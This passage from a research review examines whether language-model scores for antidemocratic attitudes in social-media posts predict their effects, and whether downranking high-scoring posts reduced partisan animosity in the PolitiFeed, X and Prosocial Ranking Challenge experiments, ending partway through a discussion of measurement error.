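Both groups did barely better than chance. The professionals did not predict meaningfully better than the public once the researchers had allowed for the public's tendency to overestimate such effects, and neither experience nor expertise on an issue made much difference. There were fewer than 400 observations per message, so the measured effects were noisy and even a perfect forecaster would have seemed to make errors. The forecasters were therefore probably somewhat better than they appeared.

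Other forecasters have done well. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, had GPT-4 forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated with the actual effects at .89, about the same as the combined forecasts of 119 experts (.87). The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only .07. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast the effects of seven messages about masks. Their forecasts correlated with the results, and academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects.

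Differences in how much the true effects vary may explain much of the contrast. Suppose a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, forecasts and effects correlate at .89. If the true effects have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, as for the ads in the 2020 non-presidential races, the correlation falls to .24. A high correlation in an experiment with large and varied effects is therefore weak evidence that a model can rank posts whose effects differ by fractions of a point.

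*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares language models' judgements of whether an argument would change someone's belief with whether real people's beliefs changed. Every model, even the strongest one tested, agreed only slightly with the human outcomes. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. Models can also produce survey answers that look like real people's, but this doesn't show that they can estimate effects, a point made in the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026). A model could imitate a typical Republican's answers very well and still be wrong about how a given post would change those answers.

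### Insults and partisan animosity

The claim is best supported for partisan animosity. *The polarizing effects of online partisan criticism* (Suhay, Bello-Pardo and Maurer, 2018) reports two experiments in which American partisans saw online criticism of the kind ordinary citizens write about their political opponents. Criticism that disparaged opponents increased affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other.

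Name-calling is one of the main cues for animosity in Jia and colleagues' codebook, so posts with insults probably both score higher and polarise readers more. But Suhay and colleagues' finding that insults polarise doesn't show that a post scored 3 polarises more than a post scored 2. It also can't be extended to the other attitudes for which the codebook uses the same cue, such as social distrust, because it concerns feelings towards the parties and doesn't show whether reading an insult makes anyone less trusting of strangers.

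### The democratic collapse video

The warning about democratic collapse in Voelkel and colleagues' megastudy shows how poorly a text's subject can predict its effect. Participants watched a video of civic unrest and police repression in countries where democracy had broken down to some degree, such as Venezuela, Russia and Turkey. The video ended with scenes from the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and a warning against complacency. Participants then answered questions about how they could protect democracy, so the effects are those of the video and the questions combined.

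The video reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.74 points, the second-largest reduction among the 25 treatments. The largest, 5.76 points, came from correcting people's exaggerated ideas of how undemocratic the other party's supporters are. But the video raised support for partisan violence by 2.29 points, the largest increase of any treatment and the only significant one.

A coder who scores the video by the attitude it expresses would give it the lowest rating for both attitudes, because it warns against both. If the coder scored it by its subject instead, both ratings would be high, because the video is full of repression and violence. Either way, the two ratings are equal, so they give no reason to expect one attitude to fall and the other to rise.

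Other treatments also had effects that their content wouldn't suggest. A news article about how nonviolent protest has historically worked better than violent protest did not significantly reduce participants' support for partisan violence. The largest reduction, 2.79 points, came from a video in which Democrats and Republicans learned that the other side was less extreme on immigration, and dehumanised them less, than they had expected. Another group read that most people in both parties belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of polarisation. This lowered animosity by 10.22 points but raised support for undemocratic practices. A post with the same message would presumably score low on all eight attitudes.

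The effects also faded. Voelkel and colleagues retested ten of the treatments about two weeks later. Among those that had worked at first, the effect on animosity had fallen to 32 percent of its original size, and the effect on undemocratic practices to 7 percent. A score that predicts a post's immediate effect may therefore be a poor predictor of lasting attitudes.

### Why readers respond differently

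The rise in support for violence after the collapse video came from the most conservative Republicans. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that the Capitol footage may be responsible, since many Republicans regard the riot as a legitimate protest. Viewers who identify with the rioters may see their own side under attack, while others see a threat to democracy.

People also respond to who is speaking. In the megastudy, an article that quoted a leader of the reader's own party rejecting violence lowered support for violence by 1.56 points. The article also reported that more than 90 percent of the party's supporters agreed, so the quote may not account for the whole effect. Campaigners sometimes have a Republican speak for a Democratic candidate, hoping that Republican voters will listen to a fellow Republican.

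Speakers can lose much of their influence when the audience sees them as hostile. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), partisan warnings about a language model's bias weakened its persuasive effect by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A warning of bias in no particular direction made almost no difference (0.03 points). Readers may similarly discount a post written by an opponent.

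Backlash can even reverse an effect. People tend to resist when they feel that someone is telling them what to think, a tendency psychologists call reactance. According to Hewitt and colleagues, campaigners worry about this with "pushy" ads, but neither pushiness nor the choice of speaker reliably predicted effects.

Readers also differ in what they notice. Maier proposes that political attacks increase dislike between parties to the extent that each voter perceives them as negative. If so, a reader's own rating of a post's hostility should predict the effect on that reader better than a coder's rating does.

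These differences matter especially for the eight attitudes, because the same insult attacks one reader's party and defends another's. Suppose each extra point of score raises animosity by 1 point among readers whose party the post attacks and has no effect on readers who share the author's party. An experiment that shows posts at random to equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would find an average b of 0.5. On a platform where nine in ten readers of a post share its author's party, the average would be only 0.1. Researchers therefore need to estimate b separately for the two groups of readers and weight the estimates by each group's share of the people who see the posts on the platform.

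### Has anyone run the full test?

No published study appears to have tested this for the eight attitudes. Jia and colleagues and Piccardi and colleagues scored posts for these attitudes, but they changed whole feeds, so their results can't be traced to single posts. The same is true of the experiments in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). Voelkel and colleagues measured all eight attitudes after single treatments, but didn't score the treatments' content. Hewitt and colleagues used many randomly assigned messages with coded content, but studied votes rather than these attitudes.

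Researchers could start with existing data by scoring the megastudy's treatments under the codebook and comparing the scores with the 200 published effects. This would be a rough check at best. With 25 treatments, a correlation has to reach about .4 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and several of the treatments were quizzes, writing tasks or a guided meditation, which are little like posts. Most were also designed to reduce the attitudes, so the check would include almost none of the high-scoring material that a ranking algorithm is meant to catch.

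## Do people's attitudes change when high-scoring posts are moved down their feeds?

Researchers have changed people's whole feeds, rather than testing single posts, and then surveyed them. They did this with a mock feed that participants read for a few minutes, with participants' own feeds on X for ten days, and on three platforms for six months. Each time, some rankings left people less hostile to the other party than others did, but it is much less clear that the scores caused the difference.

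### A mock feed of political posts

Jia and colleagues ran their main experiment in March 2023 with 1,380 Democrats and Republicans from an online participant pool. They built PolitiFeed, a website that looked like a social media feed, and filled it with political posts from the 405 that their two coders had scored. They randomly assigned participants to seven groups of about 200 people. Six groups each saw a different version of the feed, and the seventh saw no feed. Participants who saw a feed read 60 posts, which took about six minutes on average. Everyone rated the parties on the feeling thermometer.

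The table compares each group's animosity towards the other party with that of people who saw the most popular posts first (the engagement feed) and people who saw the newest posts first (the chronological feed). Negative numbers mean less animosity, and Cohen's d is in brackets.

| Feed | Compared with engagement feed | Compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Downranking: high-scoring posts at the bottom | −4.97 (.25) | −0.17 (.02) |
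| Removal: popular posts first, high-scoring ones replaced by "pro-democratic" posts | −4.48 (.20) | +0.39 (.03) |
| Content warning: popular posts first, high-scoring ones blurred | −3.21 (.18) | +1.69 (.07) |
| Ideologically balanced | −0.95 (.06) | +3.85 (.17) |
| Chronological | −4.82 (.23) | – |
| No feed | −8.07 (.40) | −3.23 (.15) |

People who saw the downranking feed were about 5 points less hostile than people who saw the engagement feed. But the downranking feed also stops favouring popular posts, as well as moving high-scoring ones down. The chronological feed doesn't favour popular posts or use the scores, and it reduced hostility almost as much. Using the scores lowered hostility by an estimated 0.17 points more than sorting by date, with a 95 percent interval from about 4.7 points less hostility to 4.4 points more. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that using the scores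 works better, although it can't rule out a sizeable benefit. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the reductions are comparable, and suggest that engagement ranking may be the main danger.

The removal feed is better evidence for the scores because it kept the popular posts first and replaced only the high-scoring ones. Animosity was 4.48 points lower than with the engagement feed. But the replacements may have been less popular than the posts they replaced, and reading pro-democratic posts may itself have affected animosity.

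The group without a feed had the least animosity, 8.07 points below the engagement group and about 3 points below the downranking group, though the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = .19). When Jia and colleagues write that downranking "reduced" animosity, they mean compared with the engagement feed. The results don't suggest that reading the downranked feed made people friendlier to the other party than having no feed.

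With seven groups there are 21 possible comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. Jia and colleagues say they used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, but their reported p-values appear to be uncorrected. For example, their table lists p = .02 for a difference of 4.97 with a standard error of 2.11, which is the value before correction. Correcting for all 21 comparisons would lower the threshold from .05 to .0024, and only two differences would remain significant, those between no feed and the engagement feed and between no feed and the balanced feed.

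Their replication makes the result more believable. In June 2023 they showed 558 new participants the engagement feed, the downranking feed with the coders' scores, or a downranking feed with GPT-4's scores. Average animosity was 74.8, 69.0 and 69.3, respectively. The differences from the engagement feed were d = .27 and .25, and this time the p-values (.02 and .036) seem to include a correction. Downranking probably leaves people less hostile than ranking by popularity does. But the replication had no chronological feed, so it can't show whether the scores were responsible.

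### Popular posts and hostile posts

A chronological feed could also work by showing people fewer hostile posts, if hostile posts tend to be popular. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological one. Tweets selected by the engagement-based algorithm expressed 0.24 standard deviations more animosity towards the other side and made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about that side. If the same was true of PolitiFeed, its chronological feed already mildly downranked hostile posts. But then a feed that put every high-scoring post last should have done better still, and there is no sign of that in the estimate.

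Chronological feeds have also had less effect on real platforms than on PolitiFeed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* cites a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which they had no effect on polarization. One reason may be that PolitiFeed contained only political posts. Jia and colleagues expect smaller effects in real feeds because they cite estimates that only about 6 percent of tweets and 2 percent of Facebook posts in people's feeds are political.

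### Undemocratic practices and other outcomes on PolitiFeed

Jia and colleagues also expected their feeds to lower support for undemocratic practices, which they measured with the four survey statements. That support didn't differ detectably between the seven groups (p = .47). They note that earlier research had also found this attitude harder to change than animosity.

The experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect. With about 200 people per group and a standard deviation of 18.5, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5.2 points, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. The best of the 25 treatments in Voelkel and colleagues' megastudy lowered support for undemocratic practices by 5.8 points, so Jia and colleagues could reliably detect only an effect close to the largest they had reason to expect. Reordering the posts can also hardly have changed how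 much support for undemocratic practices people saw, because so few of the posts supported them.

People who saw posts blurred by content warnings felt much more strongly than people with other feeds that the platform threatened free expression (d = .57 to .77). Jia and colleagues write that the warnings "backfired with conservatives", but their test for a difference between the parties across all the feeds wasn't significant (p = .40), so that conclusion is weak.

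They also report that the benefits came mainly from weak partisans. The removal feed results fit this, with d at .42 for weak partisans and .14 for strong ones. But the downranking feed had nearly the same effect on both groups (.29 and .22), though only the larger effect was statistically significant. Participants spent about as long on the downranked feed as on the engagement feed, and Democrats were more satisfied with it.

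### Ten days on X

Piccardi and colleagues tested the idea on people's own feeds in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. They recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5 percent political. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 took part in an experiment that reduced their exposure to AAPA posts and 529 in one that increased it. Each experiment had a control group whose feed kept its original order. All feeds stayed unchanged for three days, and then the treatment groups saw reranked feeds for seven days.

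In the reduced-exposure experiment, the browser extension moved every AAPA post down by its position times its score times ten, so a post in fifth place with a score of 4 dropped 200 places. The posts stayed in the feed, and Jia, who also co-wrote this study, told Northeastern Global News, "We didn't remove anything," although The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes them as removed. Half the participants saw fewer than about 94 posts a day, however, so for most people the effect was close to removal. Exposure to AAPA posts fell by 91 percent compared with the control group.

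To increase exposure, the extension added high-scoring posts to a participant's feed, choosing from those X had recommended in the past day to other participants with the same political leaning. It added about 11 posts a day on average, and exposure rose by 23 percent.

Participants rated the other party on the thermometer before the experiment and again the day after it ended. The extension also placed short surveys in the feed, which asked about the other party or about participants' emotions at that moment. The table shows differences from the control group on scales from 0 to 100, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

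| Outcome | Reduced exposure | Increased exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

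These figures come from the 2024 preprint. In the version published in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues report a shift of two points in either direction, with no detectable difference between the parties. Both intervals for the day after come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small or about twice the estimates. But warmth moved in opposite directions in two separate experiments, as the researchers had predicted, and the in-feed surveys showed the same pattern.

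Participants also probably didn't guess which answers the researchers wanted. About 74 percent said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. Piccardi and colleagues also trained a model to predict from participants' comments whether they were in the treatment or control group, and it did no better than chance.

The changes in anger and sadness appeared only in surveys shown in the feed, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that they were probably short-lived. The later survey is weak evidence for that. According to their description of the data, it asked how often people had felt each emotion "while reading social media like Twitter/X last week", on a five-point scale. Even a short-lived difference during that week should have shown up, so the null result may come from poor memory or a coarse scale. Nobody measured warmth more than a day after the experiment either, and Beckwith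 notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that it is unknown whether that change lasts.

Accounts differ on whether people used X less. The preprint reports no significant effects on engagement, although the reduced-exposure group spent 42.2 minutes a day on the site and its control group spent 46.8 (p = .10). ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, which describes the published version, says the reduced-exposure group spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw.

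### The seven other attitudes

Piccardi and colleagues also surveyed participants on the other seven attitudes, and none changed significantly after correction for multiple tests. Before the correction, reduced exposure seemed to lower biased evaluation of facts, and increased exposure seemed to raise opposition to bipartisan cooperation. These two results are weak evidence, because testing seven attitudes in two experiments makes 14 tests, which would produce 0.7 false positives on average at the usual 5 percent level.

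This doesn't show that the other attitudes stayed the same. Piccardi and colleagues chose their sample sizes to detect changes of about 2 degrees on the thermometer, and some of the other measures are cruder, such as the single question on social trust. Still, the experiment isn't evidence that downranking AAPA posts makes people less supportive of violence or undemocratic practices.

### Which kinds of post mattered?

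Piccardi and colleagues also looked for the attitudes in posts that best predicted colder feelings. They fitted a separate regression for each of the eight:

warmth after = a + b·(warmth before) + c·(share of political posts viewed that expressed the attitude).

Here c is the predicted difference in warmth between a person whose political posts all expressed the attitude and one whose posts never did. Three of the eight attitudes predicted colder feelings.

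| Attitude expressed in posts | 95% interval for c |
|---|---|
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | −26.6 to −4.4 |
| Partisan animosity | −13.5 to −2.6 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | −12.8 to −2.2 |

The numbers look large because they describe a feed going from no such posts to only such posts, and nobody's feed changes that much. At the midpoint of the interval, a 10-percentage-point increase in posts with partisan animosity is associated with a drop of about 0.8 degrees.

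The experiment randomised whose feed the extension changed, but not what X had recommended to each person or which posts they stopped to read, so these results are not randomised evidence. The regressions count a post only if it stayed on the screen for at least a second, so attacks on the other party make up a higher share of the counted posts for someone who lingers over them than for someone who scrolls past.

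A Democrat might grow angrier with Republicans during the ten days because of something on the television news. If she then started liking hostile posts, X would recommend more of them. Her warmth toward Republicans would fall as the share of hostile posts in her feed rose, which would look in the regression like evidence that the posts made her colder. Controlling for her earlier rating doesn't help, because it only measures her warmth at the start.

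The attitudes also occur together in posts. A post that rejects working with the other party often insults it too, so if a regression includes only one of these attitudes, its estimated effect will include some of the other's. Random assignment can't separate their effects either, because the extension moved posts according to their total score across the attitudes. To find out which attitude matters, researchers would need a separate treatment group for each one, in which the extension moves only posts that express that attitude.

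### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reports a much larger experiment, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025 on Facebook, Reddit and X. Its 9,386 participants used a browser extension that applied one of five ranking algorithms or left the feeds unchanged. Three of the algorithms came from a competition among researchers, and the organisers chose the other two.

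None of the five used the eight attitudes. Four scored the content of posts for something else, and the fifth chose news mainly by its source. In the table, Perspective is a set of Google classifiers for online comments. The last column gives the effect on an index of polarization, in standard deviations.

| Algorithm | What it scored | What it did | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Perspective's "bridging" qualities, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Moved high-scoring posts up | Lower, not significant |
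| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | The same qualities, minus others such as insult, identity attack, moral outrage and alienation | Moved posts up or down | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Whether a post goes against stereotypes of liberals or conservatives, according to GPT-4o | Replaced political posts | Lower, not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Whether average Republicans and Democrats would both value the post, according to a language model | Replaced posts on political and social issues | Lower, not significant |
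| Add News | Match with the user's interests; outside experts had rated the sources | Inserted posts from 95 news organisations | −0.044 |

The index combines thermometer ratings with questions about having friends in each party. Together, the five algorithms lowered it by 0.027 standard deviations (p < .05). If scores follow a bell curve, about 51 percent of people with a changed feed would fall below the control group's average, compared with 50 percent if the algorithms had no effect.

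On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* compares this with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but their figure is the change in warmth towards the other party, not the change in the gap. Part of the narrowing here came from participants cooling towards their own party, so their warmth towards the other party must have risen by less than 1.5 degrees.

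The small effect may still matter. It appeared even though the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, and a platform could rank feeds this way indefinitely. However, only 3,739 participants answered the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups.

The algorithms had no significant effect on support for partisan violence, measured with questions about sending threatening messages to the other party's leaders and using violence for political goals. None of the algorithms included a score for support for violence, so this result is little evidence about whether one would work. Empathy between the parties, well-being and knowledge of the news didn't change significantly either. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. They spent about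 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X.

Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100 (p < .05), although no algorithm scored posts for social distrust. This shows that a ranking can change an attitude without scoring posts for it. Piccardi and colleagues did score posts for social distrust and found no significant change in their participants' trust. Their sample was too small to detect a 1.7-point change reliably, so the two results don't conflict.

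### Does an effective ranking show that the score is valid?

In all of these experiments, the score affected people only by determining which posts they saw. Any other score that picked out mostly the same posts would have had much the same effect. A drop in animosity is therefore good evidence that the ranking works, but much weaker evidence that the score measures the eight attitudes.

Jia and colleagues' replication shows that a feed experiment can reveal little about the accuracy of a single rating. GPT-4 had failed to match the coders on support for undemocratic practices, yet people who saw the feed based on its ratings showed almost the same animosity as people who saw the feed based on the coders' ratings. The rating for undemocratic practices hardly affects the order of the posts, so GPT-4 could be badly wrong about it and still put the most hostile posts at the bottom.

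If moving high-scoring posts down people's feeds didn't change their attitudes, that wouldn't show that the score is invalid. A model can correctly label a post as supporting ignoring a court ruling even if the post doesn't influence the people who read it.

The results are consistent with the AAPA score simply measuring how hostile a political post is. Moving high-scoring posts changed anger, sadness and warmth towards the other party, as one would expect from moving hostile posts, and there is no clear evidence that it changed anything else. This isn't proof, because the other seven attitudes may just be harder to shift in a week.

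The treatment may also have worked partly by showing people fewer political posts. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, about 32 percent of the posts participants saw before the changes were political, and 10.6 percent of all posts were AAPA posts. Removing 91 percent of the AAPA posts would lower the political share to about 25 percent if an ordinary mix of other posts replaced them. In Jia and colleagues' study, the group without a feed read no political posts on the site and had the lowest animosity.

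None of these experiments compared the AAPA score with a plain score for insults or negativity. Researchers could do this with four groups. One would keep an unchanged feed, and the other three would each have the same number of posts moved down: AAPA posts, insulting posts, or randomly chosen political posts. If moving insulting posts reduced animosity as much as moving AAPA posts, then scoring the eight attitudes would have added nothing for reducing animosity. If moving random political posts reduced it as much, people may simply have benefited from seeing less politics.

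The closest test so far is of Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which used scores for insults and outrage and lowered polarization. But it also moved constructive posts up, and its effect wasn't statistically distinguishable from that of Uprank Bridging, which didn't penalise insults. Comparing its result with Piccardi and colleagues' doesn't help, because the two experiments used different platforms, periods and measures.

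The missing comparison would need a very large sample, because the two scores would often pick the same posts. Suppose moving AAPA posts down raises warmth by 2.1 degrees and moving insults down raises it by 1.7. With the precision Piccardi and colleagues achieved, researchers would need about 35,000 people in those two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

A cheaper experiment would move down only the posts on which the two scores disagree. One group would see fewer posts that argue politely for ignoring court rulings or rejecting election results, and another would see fewer insults from quarrels unrelated to the parties. Such polite posts rarely express the four of eight attitudes needed to meet the cut-off, so the researchers would have to lower it or recruit people who see a lot of political posts.

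## How should scores be combined over the many posts a person sees?

The feed experiments changed dozens or hundreds of posts for each person. To say that one feed is more hostile than another, or that someone saw half as much hostility as before, researchers have to combine those posts' scores into one number. The formula they use is called an aggregation rule, and the choice of rule can change which of two feeds looks more hostile.

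### Two feeds and five rules

Dora and Eli are two invented people who answer a survey on Friday evening. Dora saw two political posts a day from Monday to Thursday, each with an AAPA score of 3 out of 8. Eli saw five political posts, all on Friday, with scores of 8, 5, 4, 0 and 0. In the table, sᵢ is the score of post i, n is the number of posts, dᵢ is the number of days between seeing post i and answering the survey, and h is the half-life, the number of days a post's effect takes to halve.

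| Rule | Formula | Dora | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Σ sᵢ | 24 | 17 |
| Mean | (Σ sᵢ) / n | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Share at or above a cut-off of 4 | (number of posts with sᵢ ≥ 4) / n | 0% | 60% |
| Share at or above a cut-off of 3 | (number of posts with sᵢ ≥ 3) / n | 100% | 60% |
| Maximum | largest sᵢ | 3 | 8 |
| Decaying sum, half-life of 1 day | Σ sᵢ · 2^(−dᵢ/h), h = 1 | 5.6 | 17 |
| Decaying sum, half-life of 7 days | Σ sᵢ · 2^(−dᵢ/h), h = 7 | 18.9 | 17 |

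Dora's feed is worse by the sum, and Eli's is worse by the mean and the maximum. Under the other two rules, the answer depends on a number the researcher chooses. Lowering the cut-off by one point, or lengthening the half-life from a day to a week, makes Dora's feed the worse one.

A single study can use several rules. In their published data, Piccardi and colleagues describe each day's exposure both as the share of posts that were AAPA and as the mean score of the political posts. These two measures can easily rank people differently. Suppose two people each saw ten posts in a day, all of them political. The first person's posts all scored 4, so all of them were AAPA and the mean was 4. Six of the second person's posts scored 8 and four scored 0, so only 60 percent were AAPA, but the mean was 4.8.

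### Habituation, spacing and forgetting

Each rule makes assumptions about how readers react to repetition. Under the sum, the hundredth hostile post counts as much as the first, and two posts with a score of 3 count as much as one with a score of 6. Under the maximum, only the worst post matters. The mean doesn't change if someone reads twice as much of the same mixture, and it falls if they also read a few harmless posts. That makes sense if people form an impression of the typical post, but not if reading a post about gardening doesn't weaken the effect of an earlier insult. The share behaves the same way, and it also treats every post below the cut-off as harmless and every post above it as equally bad.

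Most people probably fall somewhere between the sum and the maximum. Habituation means that a reader reacts less to each further post of the same kind. If every post has q times the effect of the one before, n posts together have

(1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

times the effect of a single post. With q = .98, a hundred posts do as much as 43 first posts, and two hundred do as much as 49. The second hundred adds very little.

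Spacing matters if readers recover from habituation. If their sensitivity returns overnight, a hundred posts spread evenly over ten days have as much effect as 91 posts read at full sensitivity, about twice the effect of a hundred read in one evening. None of the five rules accounts for this recovery. The decaying sum does depend on timing, but it counts older posts for less, so it scores the single evening higher if that evening comes just before the survey.

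The sum, the mean, the share and the maximum ignore forgetting, so a post from last month counts as much as one from this morning. To use the decaying sum, researchers need a half-life. Voelkel and colleagues' megastudy gives a rough idea of the range because it retested participants after about two weeks. By then, 32 percent of the effect on partisan animosity and 7 percent of the effect on support for undemocratic practices remained, which implies half-lives of about 8.5 and 3.7 days if effects fade at a constant rate. The effects of posts may fade faster or slower than those of the megastudy's treatments, but the difference between the two half-lives suggests that one half-life wouldn't suit all eight attitudes.

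### How much did one post do?

Piccardi and colleagues' experiments on X allow a rough estimate of the effect of one AAPA post under the simplest rule, which counts the posts and assumes that each has the same effect. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, and 10.6 percent of the posts in their unchanged feeds were AAPA. That is about 17 AAPA posts a day, or 117 over the seven days of the treatment. The table shows the change in warmth towards the other party, measured the day after, divided by the change in the number of AAPA posts.

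| Experiment | Change in AAPA posts over seven days | Change in warmth (degrees) | Degrees per post | 95% interval per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced exposure | 107 fewer (91.2% of 117) | +2.11 | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.038 |
| Increased exposure | 27 more (23.1% of 117) | −2.48 | 0.092 | 0.006 to 0.177 |
| Increased exposure, counting every inserted post | 76 more (10.9 a day) | −2.48 | 0.033 | 0.002 to 0.063 |

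Based on the posts people saw, an added post seems to have had between four and five times the effect of a removed one. If we count every post the browser extension inserted, the ratio is less than two. But that count probably overstates how many added posts people saw, because the extension put them at random positions in the feed and participants may have stopped scrolling before they reached some of them. The extension also moved down 85.4 AAPA posts a day in the reduced-exposure group, about five times as many as participants normally saw, so the number of posts it handled is a poor guide to the number people read.

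The difference between the two estimates may not be real. It is 0.072 degrees per post, with a 95 percent interval from −0.015 to 0.159, which includes zero. If the effect were 0.023 degrees per post in both experiments, the expected changes would be about 2.4 and 0.6 degrees, both well within the intervals that Piccardi and colleagues report. These calculations treat the numbers of posts as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger.

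If the difference is real, habituation can't explain it. A reader who is used to hostile posts should react less to 27 extra ones than to losing most of the 117 they usually see, so habituation would make the added posts look weaker.

The added posts were also more extreme. The extension chose them at random from the 100 highest-scoring posts available, while the removed ones included everything scoring 4 or more. But if a post's effect is proportional to its score, this difference can explain a ratio of at most two, which would require every removed post to score 4 and every added one to score 8.

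Other differences between the two experiments are harder to quantify. X had recommended the added posts to participants with the same political leaning as the reader, so they probably attacked the other party more consistently than the removed posts. The model is also less likely to have misclassified high-scoring posts. If a third of the removed posts weren't hostile, removing that third had no effect, and the effect of each hostile post was 50% larger than it appears. Moving a post down the feed also brings up another one, which may have its own effect.

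Participants also varied widely around these averages. A person who saw the median of 94 posts a day would have lost about 64 AAPA posts over the week. Dividing 2.11 degrees by 64 gives 0.033 degrees per post, which is two-thirds more than the figure based on the average.

An experiment could test the simple count by moving down 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the AAPA posts in different groups' feeds. If all posts have equal effects, each step should raise warmth by about 0.6 degrees. If readers habituate, the last step should raise it most. This would take many more participants than the experiment with 727 people, which had a standard error of about 1 degree. Researchers would also have to choose their rule beforehand, because trying five rules on eight attitudes makes 40 tests. Outsiders can't easily use the published data to compare rules, because Piccardi and colleagues report AAPA exposure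 as daily averages for each group, not for each participant.

### Do the effects keep adding up?

The five algorithms in the six-month experiment narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by only about 1.5 degrees. If every week of reranking added another 2.11 degrees, six months would raise warmth by about 55 degrees, more than half of the thermometer, and nobody has found an effect close to that. The algorithms used other scores, but such a small change is hard to reconcile with effects that accumulate without fading. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* suggests that the experiment measured an equilibrium, since participants had used the changed feeds for several months and people take about three months to adjust to a change on a platform.

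A decaying sum also levels off. If the same number of posts arrives every day, the total grows until the amount forgotten each day equals the amount added. With a half-life of 8.5 days, a week of treatment produces about 43 percent of the final effect, so an effect of 2.11 degrees after a week would level off at just under 5 degrees. If the platform went back to the old ranking, the effect would fade with the same half-life.

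The surveys that Piccardi and colleagues put in the feed are also evidence against steady accumulation. If the effect had grown evenly over the seven days, the average effect during the week should have been about half the effect measured the day after. Instead, it was somewhat larger. Readers may react quickly and then partly recover. But the extension placed these surveys right after where it had removed or added a post, so they may have measured a reaction that lasts only minutes.

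### Joining content scores to what people saw

Most research on media effects has no browser extension and no random assignment. Communication researchers have often used linkage analysis instead, which combines two separate sources of data. They code the content of newspapers, programmes or websites, and they ask people in a survey how often they use each one. Person p's exposure is then

exposureₚ = Σ (use of outlet m by person p) × (content score of outlet m),

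summed over all outlets. The researchers test whether people with higher exposure have different attitudes, or whether their attitudes changed more between two surveys. If Dora watches a hostile talk show (score 6) five times a week and a neutral news programme (score 1) twice, her exposure is 5 × 6 + 2 × 1 = 32. This is a sum, so linkage analysis usually assumes no habituation.

Both parts contain errors. Coders and language models misread content, and people are poor at reporting how often they watch or read something. In the simplest case, where the errors are random and have nothing to do with true exposure or with attitudes, they shrink the estimated effect:

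estimated effect = true effect × V / (V + E).

Here V is the variance of true exposure between people and E is the variance of the errors. The fraction is the reliability of the exposure measure, and the shrinkage is called attenuation. If media use and content scores are unrelated, and both are expressed as deviations from their averages, the reliability of their product is the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of .7 and .6, the product's reliability is .42, so a true effect of 2 points appears as 0.84 points. A study that finds no significant effect may therefore have missed a real one.

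Simulations of linkage studies start with a known effect, add errors to the content codes and the reported media use, and then estimate the effect as a researcher would. The estimates are typically far too low, especially when the messages of interest are rare. To see why rarity matters, suppose that a classifier finds 90 percent of hostile posts and wrongly marks 5 percent of the others as hostile, and that a hostile post actually lowers warmth by 1 degree more than a non-hostile post.

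| Share of posts that are really hostile | Share of marked posts that are really hostile | Apparent difference between marked and unmarked posts |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 90% | 0.85 degrees |
| 1% | 15% | 0.15 degrees |

The classifier is equally good in both rows, but when hostile posts are rare, most of the posts it marks are false alarms, which dilute the effect. About 33 percent of political posts in Piccardi and colleagues' baseline data counted as AAPA, so the dilution may be modest for the total score. Coders found support for undemocratic practices in only about 1 percent of the posts in Jia and colleagues' test, so false alarms could hide nearly the whole effect for that item.

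Classification errors can also inflate an estimated effect. If the same classifier scores thousands of posts for each person, chance errors nearly cancel, and the observed share of hostile posts is close to 5 percent plus .85 times the true share. Two people whose true shares differ by 10 percentage points then appear to differ by only 8.5. A researcher who divides the difference in their attitudes by 8.5 instead of 10 overestimates the effect per percentage point.

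Bachl and Scharkow (2017), in *Correcting Measurement Error in Content Analysis*, propose a remedy called matrix back-calculation. Researchers estimate how often coders or classifiers confuse one category with another, then use those error rates to work backwards from the observed shares to the true ones. With two categories the calculation is simple:

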